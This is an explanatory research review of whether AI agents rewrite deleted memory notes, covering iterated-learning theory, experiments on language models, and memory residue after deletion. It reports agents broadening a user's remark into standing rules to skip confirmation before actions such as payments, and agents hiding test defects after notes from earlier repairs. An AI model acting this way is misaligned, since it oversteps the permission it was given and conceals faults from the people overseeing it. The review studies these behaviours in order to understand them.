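The rewrite rate combines the model's tendencies with its circumstances. Let $f$ be the share of sessions in which a triggering situation occurs, such as a user saying "stop asking me". Let $q_1$ be the chance that the agent writes the note in such a session, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so in any other session. Then

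$$h = f\,q_1 + (1-f)\,q_0$$

If $q_0$ is above zero, the agent can write the note again in any job, because the weights can produce it without a particular trigger. For example, an agent that sometimes skips confirmation without being prompted to might finish a task that way, see that nothing went wrong, and record the shortcut in its notes. If $q_0$ is zero, the note returns only when someone or something triggers it again.

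Two agents can have the same rewrite rate for these different reasons. Suppose one agent writes the note in 5 percent of its sessions, regardless of what happens in them. The other writes it only when a user complains about being asked, which happens in a tenth of its sessions, and then only half the time. Both have $h = 0.05$, so their notes return equally fast after a deletion. If the company moves both agents to a team that complains in one session out of a hundred, the first agent's rate stays at 5 percent while the second's falls to 0.5 percent. With the same loss rate as before, the second agent's note is then present in only a third of sessions in the long run.

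The second agent's value would return only if the model were still inclined to write it and users still complained about questions, so the developer could attribute the value to either the weights or the users. A user who deletes the note but keeps complaining about questions contributes to the value's return.

### The theorem on iterated learning

Cognitive scientists have a precise version of the idea that repeated copying brings out the copier's tendencies. In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of the previous one, as when children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up.

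Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each has a prior $P(z)$, the probability it gives to a hypothesis $z$, here a language, before it has heard anything. It then receives some data $y$, such as a few sentences, and computes the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis in the light of the data:

$$P(z \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid z)\,P(z)}{P(y)}$$

Each learner samples from the posterior, so it adopts a hypothesis with 70 percent posterior probability 70 percent of the time. It then produces new data from that hypothesis, and the next learner sees only those data. All learners have the same prior. According to the theorem, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis $z$ approaches the prior probability $P(z)$, whatever data the first learner received.

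The proof has two steps. First, suppose that a learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data it produces then have probability $P(y) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)P(z)$, and the next learner adopts $z$ with probability

$$\sum_y P(z \mid y)\,P(y) \;=\; \sum_y P(y \mid z)\,P(z) \;=\; P(z)$$

because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to one. So once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there. The second step uses a standard result about Markov chains, which are processes where the next state depends only on the present one. If such a chain has finitely many states, can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle, it has only one distribution that stays the same from step to step, and it approaches that distribution from every start. Here that distribution is the prior.

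Griffiths and Kalish's intuition is that the first learner's data are a single piece of information that matters less with every step, while the prior acts again at each one.

For an agent, each session corresponds to a learner, the weights to the shared prior, a view of how to act to the hypothesis, and the notes to the data. A note that conflicts with the weights should fade over many rewritings, even if no one deletes it. How long this takes depends on how much there is to transmit. In an analysis listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the number of generations for a language with $n$ yes-or-no features grows in proportion to $n \log n$, slightly faster than $n$.

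However, the theorem does not predict the climb from 0.29 to 0.67 in the table. An agent with an empty store has no data, so its posterior is its prior, which is already where the theorem predicts the chain will end. Its average behaviour should therefore stay at the baseline. One agent might write itself a strong note by chance and follow it for months, but another would write the opposite, so the average over many agents would not move.

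An example with two languages shows how deleting a note differs from replacing it with its opposite. Suppose the first language has a prior probability of 60 percent, the languages agree about half of all objects, and each learner hears one utterance from a speaker who makes errors 5 percent of the time. If the chain starts with a speaker of the second language, the formulas of Griffiths and Kalish give the next learner a 36 percent chance of adopting the first language. The chance rises to 50 percent for the learner after that and 59 percent for the fifth learner. A learner who hears nothing has a 60 percent chance immediately. This chain follows the same algebra as the model of a note that is present or absent, with the chances of switching between languages in place of $h$ and $d$.

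An agent's behaviour can therefore return to well above the baseline only if the agent breaks at least one of the theorem's conditions, and real agents break several.

### Tests on language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether GPT-4, now several generations old, behaves like these learners. Its weights stayed fixed, and information passed from step to step only through the prompt, as it does with notes. In one task, the prompt gave a man's current age and GPT-4 predicted how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction for the next prompt. The researchers ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task.

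The researchers estimated that the chains settled after 1 to 11 steps, depending on the question. The resulting distributions resembled those psychologists had obtained from people with the same method. For judgements about causes, the researchers also used the distribution to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. On three of four measures, it predicted them better than a prior that treats all values as equally likely, though mostly by small margins. This supports the idea that the chains recovered something about the weights, but the experiment depended on a program that drew new data correctly from each answer. An agent has no such program between its sessions and writes the next session's notes itself.

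A coin-flip experiment revealed a problem with inferring a model's prior from repeated predictions. GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100, and a program used the prediction to generate ten new flips for the next round. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails, which would be a strange belief about coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offered another explanation. A model that just repeats the proportion it sees will answer 70 when shown seven heads out of ten. The random draws move the proportion up and down until a set of ten is all heads or all tails, after which it can never change. The chance of ending at all heads equals the starting proportion of heads, so the result depends on the first data and isn't evidence of a prior.

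Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting point. GPT-4o-mini behaved like the copier, in that its final distribution depended on the first set of flips. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached the same distribution from every starting point, with the two Claude models settling around an even split. GPT-4o always moved towards all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only trap. On life expectancy, the starting point had no lasting effect on any of the models. So whether the starting point matters depends on the model and the question. An agent that copies its notes faithfully would keep a value that someone planted early, and a deletion would also last.

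In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran a version in which the learning takes place in the weights. For ten generations, they trained a fresh copy of the same base model on text written by the previous copy. One set of chains began with ordinary text and another with artificially regular text. They scored how consistently the text used similar sentence forms for similar meanings. In the chains that began with regular text, the score started at 0.52 and rose to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. In the chains that began with ordinary text, it peaked at 0.47 and fell to 0.31. The two sets therefore ended close together despite their different starts, as one would expect from the theorem, although the experiment used only one measure of language and did not test values.

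Models that repeatedly rewrite a text are closer to agents that reorganise their notes. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, each time seeing only the previous version. When the model always chose its most likely next word, the text soon stopped changing or repeated in a short cycle. Given "We begin with a prologue," Qwen2.5 7B alternated between "start" and "begin", while Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". With some randomness in the choice of words, new versions kept appearing for much longer. The differences between the models fit the premise that weights bias what a model writes, but they are differences in wording, and all the quoted versions would have the same effect on an agent that read them.

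Other chains drift in content as well as wording. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment in which models passed texts along as in a game of telephone, and the toxicity and positivity of the texts moved towards stable levels. It also describes 700 loops in which one model turned text into an image and another turned the image back into text. These loops converged strongly, ending in only 12 visual motifs, but they did not all end in the same one.

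### Where agents depart from the theorem

New evidence arrives in every session of an agent's work, whereas the theorem's learners see nothing but the previous learner's output. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, extended the theorem to learners who also observe events. If the world supplies events $x$ with probability $Q(x)$, and each learner sees a representative sample, the chain approaches approximately

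$$\sum_x P(z \mid x)\,Q(x)$$

This is the average of what learners would believe after seeing the events that actually occur. If events have no bearing on the hypothesis, $P(z \mid x)$ equals $P(z)$ and the formula reduces to the prior, so the weights alone determine the result. Otherwise the result also depends on $Q$, which for an agent means its users and tasks.

In this version, a deleted value can actually return. Just after a deletion, the agent is at its prior. As later sessions add events and the notes preserve them, the agent moves back towards the average. If users keep asking for speed, that average can be far above the baseline.

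Perfors and Navarro tested the idea on people, who learned made-up words for 36 squares that differed in size and shade. In chains of 20, each person learned from the previous person's answers. The final words sorted the squares by whichever feature, size or shade, divided them into two clear groups. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the final words scored about 0.7 against that grouping and below 0.1 against the other. There were only two chains for each set of squares, but the difference was large. The people presumably had similar priors throughout, so changing the squares was enough to change the words they converged on.

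Evidence can also make a deleted value less likely to return. In the simulations in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), each learner received a message from the previous learner and a sample from the true distribution. Giving learners two samples instead of one made the chain learn faster. An agent that keeps seeing unchecked payments go wrong may likewise write a note in favour of checking, even if its weights incline it not to check. But it must first find out about the losses, which may not happen in the session that caused them.

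Old notes also accumulate, so an agent may read the output of many earlier sessions. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, showed that the theorem's prediction can fail when learners hear more than one speaker. In one of his simulations, the prior gave one of two grammars a probability of 60 percent, speakers made errors 5 percent of the time, and each learner heard three utterances. When all three came from one speaker, 60 percent of the population ended up with the favoured grammar, as the theorem predicts. When they could come from different speakers and both grammars started out equally common, 98 percent did.

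This happens because these learners give too much weight to a majority. With a 5 percent error rate, an utterance that fits one grammar counts 19 to 1 in its favour. Two utterances for one grammar and one for the other therefore leave odds of 19 to 1, even though the speakers are split 2 to 1. Each generation exaggerates the majority it finds, until nearly everyone uses the same grammar.

Which grammar takes over then depends on the initial shares. In this example, the favoured grammar took over if it started above about 45 percent, and otherwise the other one did. If agents weigh their notes in the same way, deleting one of ten similar notes will achieve little, because the other nine will still outweigh any exception. Emptying the store is a bigger intervention, because the first few notes written afterwards could form a different majority and lead the agent to a different value. Smith's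 result assumes that learners must pick a single grammar and ignore the possibility that their sources use different ones. A model that reads the dates and circumstances of its notes might do better.

Models also don't sample exactly from a posterior. Griffiths and Kalish show that if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis, the chain exaggerates the prior. In the two-language example, 95 percent of learners then end up with the favoured language, whether its prior is 51 percent or 94 percent. A weak preference in the weights can therefore produce nearly the same result as a strong one. Something similar could happen to an agent that skips confirmation in 60 percent of tasks and writes "skip confirmation" in its notes. The note leaves out the other 40 percent, so an agent that follows it will skip confirmation more often than that.

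Many harnesses also keep the notes that help with tasks and drop the rest. The theorem does not account for such selection, but Guo and colleagues tested a form of it. When they kept only the 70 percent of passages that scored best on tests such as answering questions, the language stayed consistent over the generations. When they kept a random 70 percent, it did not. By the same logic, a note about skipping confirmation is more likely to persist if the harness judges notes by how quickly the agent finishes its work.

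Finally, the theorem needs a chain that can get from any state to any other. Some chains can't, or do so too rarely to matter. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) had BERT, an early language model, repeatedly hide and refill single words in a sentence. Some chains repeated the same sentence for 5,000 rounds, because when one word of a phrase such as "Papua New Guinea" was hidden, the remaining words led BERT to restore it. The researchers fixed this by giving each round a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping the whole sentence and restarting the chain.

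Clearing an agent's store is a restart of this kind. If the agent has only one stable state, the deletion only delays its return there. If it has several, a restart can move it from one to another, which might be better or worse. Herd left open this question of whether an agent's eventual values depend on which conclusions it reached first. Cui and Yu's method suggests testing this by giving copies of the same model different starting notes, letting them work, and checking whether they end up with the same notes.

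## Do agents that start again write the same notes?

None of the experiments below directly tests whether an agent writes a value again after its notes are deleted, though such a study may exist elsewhere. A direct test would wait until an agent had written a note that changed its behaviour, delete every copy of the note, and then follow the agent through new sessions in which it could write again. The evidence here is indirect and comes mostly from agents that start with no notes. This is a fair substitute because a complete deletion returns an agent to its starting point, so starting an agent three times shows roughly what it would write at first and after each of two deletions.

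### Six models with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (September 2025), Stefan Szeider ran six models three times each. He started every run with an empty memory and told the agent in the prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store, read and delete notes, and could message a human operator, who gave short replies. Each time the agent finished a response, the harness started it again, for ten cycles per run.

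Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents chose a project and carried it out. One o3 agent studied how ants find routes, designed an algorithm based on their behavior, wrote the code and looked for bugs in it. Other agents developed philosophical accounts of their own nature. An Opus 4.1 agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to itself. The remaining agents ran experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.

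| Model | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | project | project | project |
| o3 | project | project | project |
| Opus 4.1 | own nature | own nature | own nature |
| Sonnet 4 | own nature | self-experiment | self-experiment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | own nature | self-experiment | own nature |
| Grok 4 | own nature | self-experiment | project |

Two runs of the same model share a pattern in 11 of 18 pairs (61 percent), compared with 37 of 135 pairs (27 percent) for runs of different models. If the 18 pattern labels were assigned at random, three or more models would have three matching runs only about 1 percent of the time. All the models received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus 4.1 wrote about itself.

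This is evidence that GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 would write similar notes again after a deletion. Opus filled its notes with thoughts about its own nature in all three runs, so it would probably have done so again if someone had erased them after the first run and restarted it. Grok 4 did something different each time, so deleting its notes would probably have changed what it wrote next, but unpredictably. Its weights may not strongly favour any pattern, in which case small differences early in a run could determine the rest.

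The agents took up the same kind of activity again, but their notes differed. One GPT-5 agent refined a series of designs, while another built a system for managing personal knowledge. Their tendency to take on projects is also a weak example of a value, because the experiment did not test whether it affected how they handled work for a user.

With only three runs per model, a model that followed its main pattern in just 37 percent of runs would still follow it in all three 5 percent of the time. Szeider also derived the patterns from these same runs, which could make the runs group more neatly by model than if someone had sorted them without knowing which model produced each one.

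The runs used low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 it nearly always picks the most likely one. Three runs from the same prompt may therefore be nearly identical, so their agreement is little evidence of what the model would do after a slightly different start. Low temperature does not guarantee agreement, however, since Grok 4's runs varied even at 0.

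The prompt also gave the agent some reason to think about its own nature, whichever model it ran on. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it existed in cycles and called its last message in each cycle a private note to itself. The operator's replies may have added to this. Opus 4.1 sent the operator 7.7 messages per run on average and o3 sent 0.7, so the model that always turned to examining itself also received far more human replies. In one Opus run, the operator remarked on being mortal, and the agent then made the end of their conversation a central theme.

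The harness kept the full message history throughout each run, so agents never had to rely on their notes to start a new session. The experiment therefore shows what an agent writes first, but not whether those notes would affect later sessions. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Later studies of agents left alone

In a much larger study, *Read and Ignore* (November 2026), Kozachek and Srivastava placed ten models in simulated public offices, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. In most runs, they gave the models open instructions such as "Do what you want." They ran each combination of model, prompt and office 15 times at a temperature of 0.7, then repeated one combination for each model. For nine of the ten models, the most common outcome was the same both times.

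This is weaker support for regeneration than it seems, because seven of the nine models most often wrote no file. For an eighth, a newer Claude model stood in for the original, so the weights had changed. Only Apertus 8B kept its weights and usually wrote boilerplate in both runs. The tenth model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from mostly writing nothing to mostly writing boilerplate, with the same weights and prompt. No notes passed from one run to the next.

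*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the question. The researchers gave thirteen agents a virtual body on a small simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. All ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and began with identical files and no task, although one file described them as curious and easily bored. Every hour, the harness cleared the agent's context and restored the island but left the agent's notes in place. Each agent ran for thirty hours, so it had to rely on its notes to keep what it learned across 29 restarts.

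By the end, twelve of the thirteen agents had recorded how to combine jumping and moving to reach a platform. Almost all had recorded that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, but only seven had recorded that throwing an object during a jump is useful. Mistakes varied more. One agent wrongly noted that it had to throw blocks to stack them reliably, while others recorded different errors or none. Agents with the same weights in the same world therefore wrote some notes nearly every time, others about half the time and some perhaps only once.

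Cloos and colleagues also removed every mention of the cube-making technique from one agent's notes, then asked it to build as many five-block towers as it could in an hour. The island has twelve cubes, enough for two towers. Over five attempts, the edited agent built two towers on average, compared with six for the same agent with its notes intact, so it evidently did not rediscover the technique in most attempts.

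The same test on thirteen new agents gives a rough idea of how fast the knowledge might return. Two of them built more than two towers, which required finding the technique during the hour. If the hourly chance is therefore about 15 percent, an agent has a 99 percent chance of finding the technique within 30 hours, which is consistent with almost all the original agents having found it. The estimate is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for the hourly chance runs from about 2 to 45 percent, and because an agent ordered to build towers has more reason to look for extra cubes. Still, it suggests that the edited agent would probably have recovered its lost note after another day or two on the island, which a one-hour test is too short to show.

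Cube-making is a skill, however, and any agent on the island can learn it by throwing the rock hard enough. The physics stays the same after the notes are deleted, but the requests that lead an agent to a value such as skipping confirmation may change.

The island also shows how notes can make identical agents diverge. One agent drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It began each session by reading a list of the figures it had already made, then chose one that wasn't on the list. Twelve other agents with the same weights and starting files spent their thirty hours differently, so without its list this agent might well have taken up something else. *OpenLife* (2026) reports a similar divergence among six long-running agents. Their unprompted writing became easier to tell apart over time, although the measure compares topics and does not establish a stable personality.

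An agent that doesn't record a finished task may choose it again. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent chose its own tasks over several runs. It sometimes finished a task without noting it, then generated the same task in the next run. Its choices included a calculator, a password generator and a leap year checker, which the paper attributes to patterns in the model's training data. The notes kept this agent from repeating itself, so deleting them would make it more likely to return to its usual first choices.

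### How a user's remark becomes a rule

Most of these agents had no user, whereas the note about confirmation began with a user's remark. Liang and colleagues measured how often agents turn such a remark into a rule. In 120 sessions with each of five Claude models, the user dismissed a request for confirmation during a minor chore. Between 69 and 94 percent of the resulting notes, depending on the model, stated a standing rule for future sessions. For GPT-5.6, the share was 15 percent.

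The researchers also rated how much each instruction and each note permitted, on a five-level scale from one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The Claude models wrote 599 notes in 600 sessions, and 93 percent of the notes were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. The harness's prompt encouraged note-taking by reminding the models to keep a note about the user for future sessions.

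The following estimates of what happens when a user repeats the request after a deletion are inferred, because Liang and colleagues did not delete a note and start again. With the same weights, the same prompt and a similar remark, a Claude model should write a standing rule again about 69 to 94 percent of the time. If the user makes the remark in one session out of ten, the rewrite rate is 7 to 9 percent per session, and the rule has an even chance of returning within about 7 to 10 sessions. For GPT-5.6, the rate would be 1.5 percent per session, with an even chance of return within about 46 sessions. Agents may start skipping checks again sooner than these figures suggest, because narrower notes also led them to skip checks.

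The figure of one session in ten may also be too low just after a deletion. While the agent has the note, it doesn't ask for confirmation, so the user has nothing to object to. Once the note is deleted, the agent starts asking again, and a user who disliked the questions will probably object within the first few. The more completely the deletion restores the old behaviour, the sooner the user may repeat the remark that led to the note.

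This inference applies only to a user who wants the same thing as before and asks for it in much the same way. Someone who deleted the note because the agent had sent money to the wrong account may now welcome the questions, or may say "don't ask about temporary files" instead of "don't ask".

How much a user deletes may matter as well. In a further test, Liang and colleagues placed a profile of the user's unrelated interests, such as gardening, in the notes before the chore. The longer the profile, the fewer standing rules Sonnet 4.6 wrote. This model may therefore be most likely to write a broad rule when its notes are empty, and it could rewrite a deleted line less often if the other notes remain than if the user clears everything.

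Notes about procedures can take effect after a single session, but this varies between models. In the experiments with outdated tests, notes from one legitimate repair led Sonnet 4.6 to hide 52 percent of the defects in later tasks, compared with 11 percent without notes. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 54 and 3 percent. Opus 4.7 hid about 10 percent after one session, slightly below its rate without notes, but 70 percent after five.

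If a developer cleared the notes of all three models, much of the behaviour would probably return in the two Sonnet models after the next legitimate repair, and in Opus 4.7 after several repairs. This is also an inference, and the number of sessions is uncertain because each figure is based on only six notes. Opus 4.8 hid 41 percent of defects after ten sessions and 18 percent after fifteen, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the particular notes.

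### Self-descriptions and corrected errors

Agents can also revise how they describe themselves. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they died if they ran out of water. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Each had a fixed profile and an editable copy of it, which listed values, goals, personality traits and moral boundaries. Once a character had stored enough important memories, the model received both versions and either revised the copy or left it unchanged. The researchers ran the simulation nine times with the same characters, using three levels of water loss.

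In those runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 of them, or 24 percent, concerned self-deception. A character named Seraveth wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy," and a ruthless character promised not to disguise a desire for power in spiritual language. Characters with very different profiles arrived at the same theme, so it probably came from something they shared, which could be the model's weights or the prompt. The prompt placed their old and current self-descriptions side by side, which may encourage a model to look for self-deception even though the prompt never mentions it. Running a version without profiles would help to separate the two explanations, but Ng and colleagues did not do this.

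Nobody in this experiment deleted a boundary to see whether the character would write it again. The count of 27 also pools all nine runs, so it doesn't show that any one character wrote the same boundary each time it started again. Many never had the chance to. For example, one character, Hale, revised its profile five times in one run but died before its first reflection in six others. A boundary in a profile is also only a self-description, so it may not affect what the character does.

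*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) describes an error that did return after a correction. Its agents keep a single running summary, which a small language model rewrites at every step from the previous summary, the last action and the latest observation. In one run, the agent was in a kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its summary placed it in a bathroom and described the pot as holding an unknown substance. The next update corrected the location but not the mistake about the pot. Later the summary gave the wrong location again, although the agent was still in the kitchen. The mistake about the pot remained even after the agent had observed several times that it was empty, then became vague and finally disappeared without a correction.

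The location error returned after correct text had replaced it, so replacing a bad note with a good one doesn't guarantee that later updates will keep the good one. But Choi and colleagues chose this run after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how often errors return. The error also concerned a fact about the agent's surroundings, not a value. Other text in the summary, such as the surviving mistake about the pot, may have prompted the model to repeat the wrong location, in which case the cause would be residue.

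### Other reasons for a repeated note

When an agent writes a deleted note again, the weights may not be the cause, because other things also stayed the same. Even if no copy of the note survived, there are at least three other explanations.

| What stayed the same | How it could bring the note back | What to change to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It asks for a certain kind of note | Reword the instructions |
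| Users | They repeat the remark behind the note | Bring in users with other wishes |
| Task or environment | It teaches the same lesson again | Assign different work |
| Weights | They favour the note in many circumstances | Run another model |

A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model does something. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their open prompts for two models without changing the meaning. In the education office, Qwen2.5 7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all under another. The content of the files depended more on the model than on the wording. Under every rewording and in every office, Llama 3.1 8B wrote boilerplate, while Qwen wrote files with details that matched the office's records.

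The same environment can have opposite effects on two models. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their offices, which had records to read, with an almost empty workspace. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a file or set itself a task in 11 percent of runs in the almost empty workspace and 32 percent in the offices. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 49 to 34 percent. Neither the records nor the models' weights alone explain these results.

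A user's request and a model's weights can shape different parts of the same note. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, when users asked for speed on one chore, the models wrote about speed instead of confirmation, so the user's words determined the topic. But 77 to 99 percent of each model's notes on these sessions turned the request into a lasting goal. Only 6 percent of the Claude models' notes tied it to that chore, compared with 22 percent for GPT-5.6. The chores and remarks were the same, so the models probably explain most of this difference. The tools may also have contributed, because the Claude models used Anthropic's built-in memory tool and GPT-5.6 received the same commands in another form.

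Notes may also count as repeated because a researcher defines "the same note" loosely. In Szeider's experiment, which had only three patterns, different models matched in 27 percent of pairs, although they shared no weights. A note that returns after a deletion is therefore evidence about the weights only if other models write it less often when given the same prompt, users and tasks.

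## Can the value return from copies that were not deleted?

Suppose the user in the running example deletes the line about confirmation, and two weeks later the agent again sends a payment without asking. The weights may have led the agent to write the rule again, or it may have found a copy of the old rule elsewhere. A note can be copied to many places, and most delete commands remove only one copy.

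### Where one note leaves traces

According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), derivatives of a single item can remain in dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, shared stores and audit records. An agent's work files, its current session and its developer's training data can also hold traces. The table gives invented examples of what the note about confirmation could leave in several of these places.

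| Place | What it might hold | How it could affect a later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Session summary | "User prefers no check-ins" | The harness loads the summary in place of the note |
| Reflection on past work | "Pausing to ask wastes the user's time" | The agent applies the lesson to every task |
| Search index | The old text, hidden but not erased | A search returns it if the index fails to filter it out |
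| Transcript | The user's original remark | The agent rereads it and infers the rule again |
| Work files | A payment script with its confirmation step switched off | The script skips the check, whatever the notes contain |
| Running session | The note, loaded before the deletion | The agent follows it until the session ends |
| Training data | An unchecked payment, logged as a success | A later model learns the habit |

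*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts residue by what it does. Content residue is text that someone can still read. Behavioural residue influences decisions. Derivational residue allows someone to reconstruct the deleted item from summaries, skills or files. One kind can be present without another. A copy in last night's backup is content residue, but it doesn't affect the agent unless someone restores the backup. The payment script changes what happens but doesn't state the rule, so searching the notes for "confirmation" won't find it.

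*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores every past revision for auditing and leaves outdated ones out of searches unless someone asks for them. The survey also warns that a claim in a user's profile can stay active after the conversation behind it is gone. An agent might still describe its user as "decisive, values autonomy" when no remaining record supports this.

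Lin and colleagues point out that an agent with clean notes can also use tools to retrieve deleted information, by searching documents, querying a database or following an old link. In the running example, the agent might open the payment script, infer that the team doesn't want confirmations, and write that in its notes.

### How much ordinary deletion leaves behind

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* measures how much deleted information survives in summaries. The researchers put random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" into users' chats. There are billions of possible strings, so an agent that repeats one must have got it from memory. In a deletion test on 50 chat histories, they removed the string from the raw chat but kept the summaries of key facts. The string was still recoverable in 21 percent of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 22 percent with GPT-4o-mini. With Gemma,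 the rate was the same when they deleted nothing. The recovery rate fell to zero when they rewrote the summaries from the cleaned chat, and also when they deleted or redacted the string everywhere.

The summaries usually lacked the string because the model had left it out when it wrote them. Deleting the raw chat removed nothing from the summaries, so the result does not show that this deletion works four times out of five. A preference may survive more often than a random string, since a summary of key facts about a user is supposed to include preferences. The test also counted only exact matches, so it could not have detected a reworded preference.

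In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted more natural secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5 7B write summaries and facts from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file in the system. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. In another version, each item had its own encryption key, and the system destroyed the key of the original message. The attacker still recovered 67, all from text the model had written.

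The 67 figure is more relevant to what an agent will do. Ordinary deletion also leaves old rows in a database file until something overwrites them. A thief can read those rows, but a harness doesn't load them. Ameur and colleagues found similar leftovers in mem0, an open-source memory system. After they asked it to delete several memories, no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in its files. Its delete operation copies the old text into a history table.

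Users often just ask the assistant to forget something. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 135 such requests on six memory systems. They also ran each conversation with small talk in place of the request, to check that the system had stored the item. No system handled more than 2 of the requests (1.5 percent) correctly. Besides forgetting the item, a system had to keep unrelated memories, learn a similar new fact and resist attempts to extract the old one. Some failures came from deleting too much, so the result does not mean that copies survived in every failed case.

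### Finding everything that came from a note

To delete all the copies, a system has to know which items came from the note. Ameur and colleagues cautiously count an item as derived from a source if the source, or anything derived from it, was in the context when the model wrote the item. What a model writes depends only on its context, its weights and chance, so if nothing in the context came from the deleted source, the new text can't depend on that source.

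The rule removes a lot of harmless material. Suppose a user deletes each message with probability $p$, and a memory draws on $f$ messages, directly or through earlier summaries. The memory survives only if all $f$ messages do, which has probability

$$(1-p)^f$$

If each message is deleted with probability $p = 0.01$, a memory that draws on 4 messages has a 96 percent chance of surviving, while one that draws on 100 has a 37 percent chance. In the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, memories written from whole sessions drew on about 180 messages on average, and deleting 1 percent of the messages erased 73 percent of the memories. When the model wrote from four messages at a time, the same rate of deletion erased 3.8 percent.

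Having the model rewrite its memories from the remaining messages can recover most of the lost answer quality. In the whole-session version, a score for answer quality fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 after the rewriting. But this repair can also bring back the deleted value. If the user in the running example also dismissed questions in two other chats, the model will reread those chats during the repair and may write the same rule again.

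*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes everything derived from a deleted or corrected item out of use before repairing anything. The system then rebuilds what it can from valid material and restores only the items that pass a set of checks. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected items in use. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its design as long as its record of which items were derived from which is complete. After deletions, it restored only 22 percent of the items it classed as repairable on one benchmark and 5 percent on another.

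The need for a complete record is a serious weakness. When the researchers dropped 1 percent of the links between items, 17.7 percent of the affected items stayed in use. When they dropped 5 percent, 62 percent did. A missing link leaves everything further down the chain in place. If the link between the note about confirmation and a summary of it is missing, the system will keep the summary and every lesson the agent later drew from it. A folder of plain text notes has no links unless the harness records them.

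### A restored self-description with its memories left in place

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested what happens when someone corrects the most visible text and leaves the rest. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, had a file describing it as careful, thorough and aware of uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive agent that gives few caveats. The agent then received messages from a user who wanted speed, such as a request to remember that momentum matters more than completeness, and decided whether to store them. Finally, Tallam restored the careful description but kept the memories.

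The agent answered five questions about risky decisions, including a suspicious payment and an emergency software patch. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how strongly it showed the decisive style and on how well it matched the description in effect at the time.

| Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | none | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | none | 7.0 | 7.0 |
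| Decisive | kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful again | kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that remained after the reversal is

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = \frac{3.4}{5.0} = 0.68$$

About two thirds of the change therefore survived, although the description was exactly as it had been at the start. On the other ratings, the same calculation shows that 65 percent of the shift towards immediate action and 94 percent of the loss of thoroughness remained.

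These numbers come from one model family and one judge. The averages are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with one answer to each of the five questions. In that case, a one-point difference in one rating of the restored agent would change the ratio by 0.04.

The cause of the remaining shift is also unclear. The memories recorded a user's repeated requests for speed, and an agent with the careful description might have stored and followed the same requests. Tallam did not run that comparison. The experiment shows that memories can keep a behaviour going after someone restores the self-description, but not that the edited description shaped those memories.

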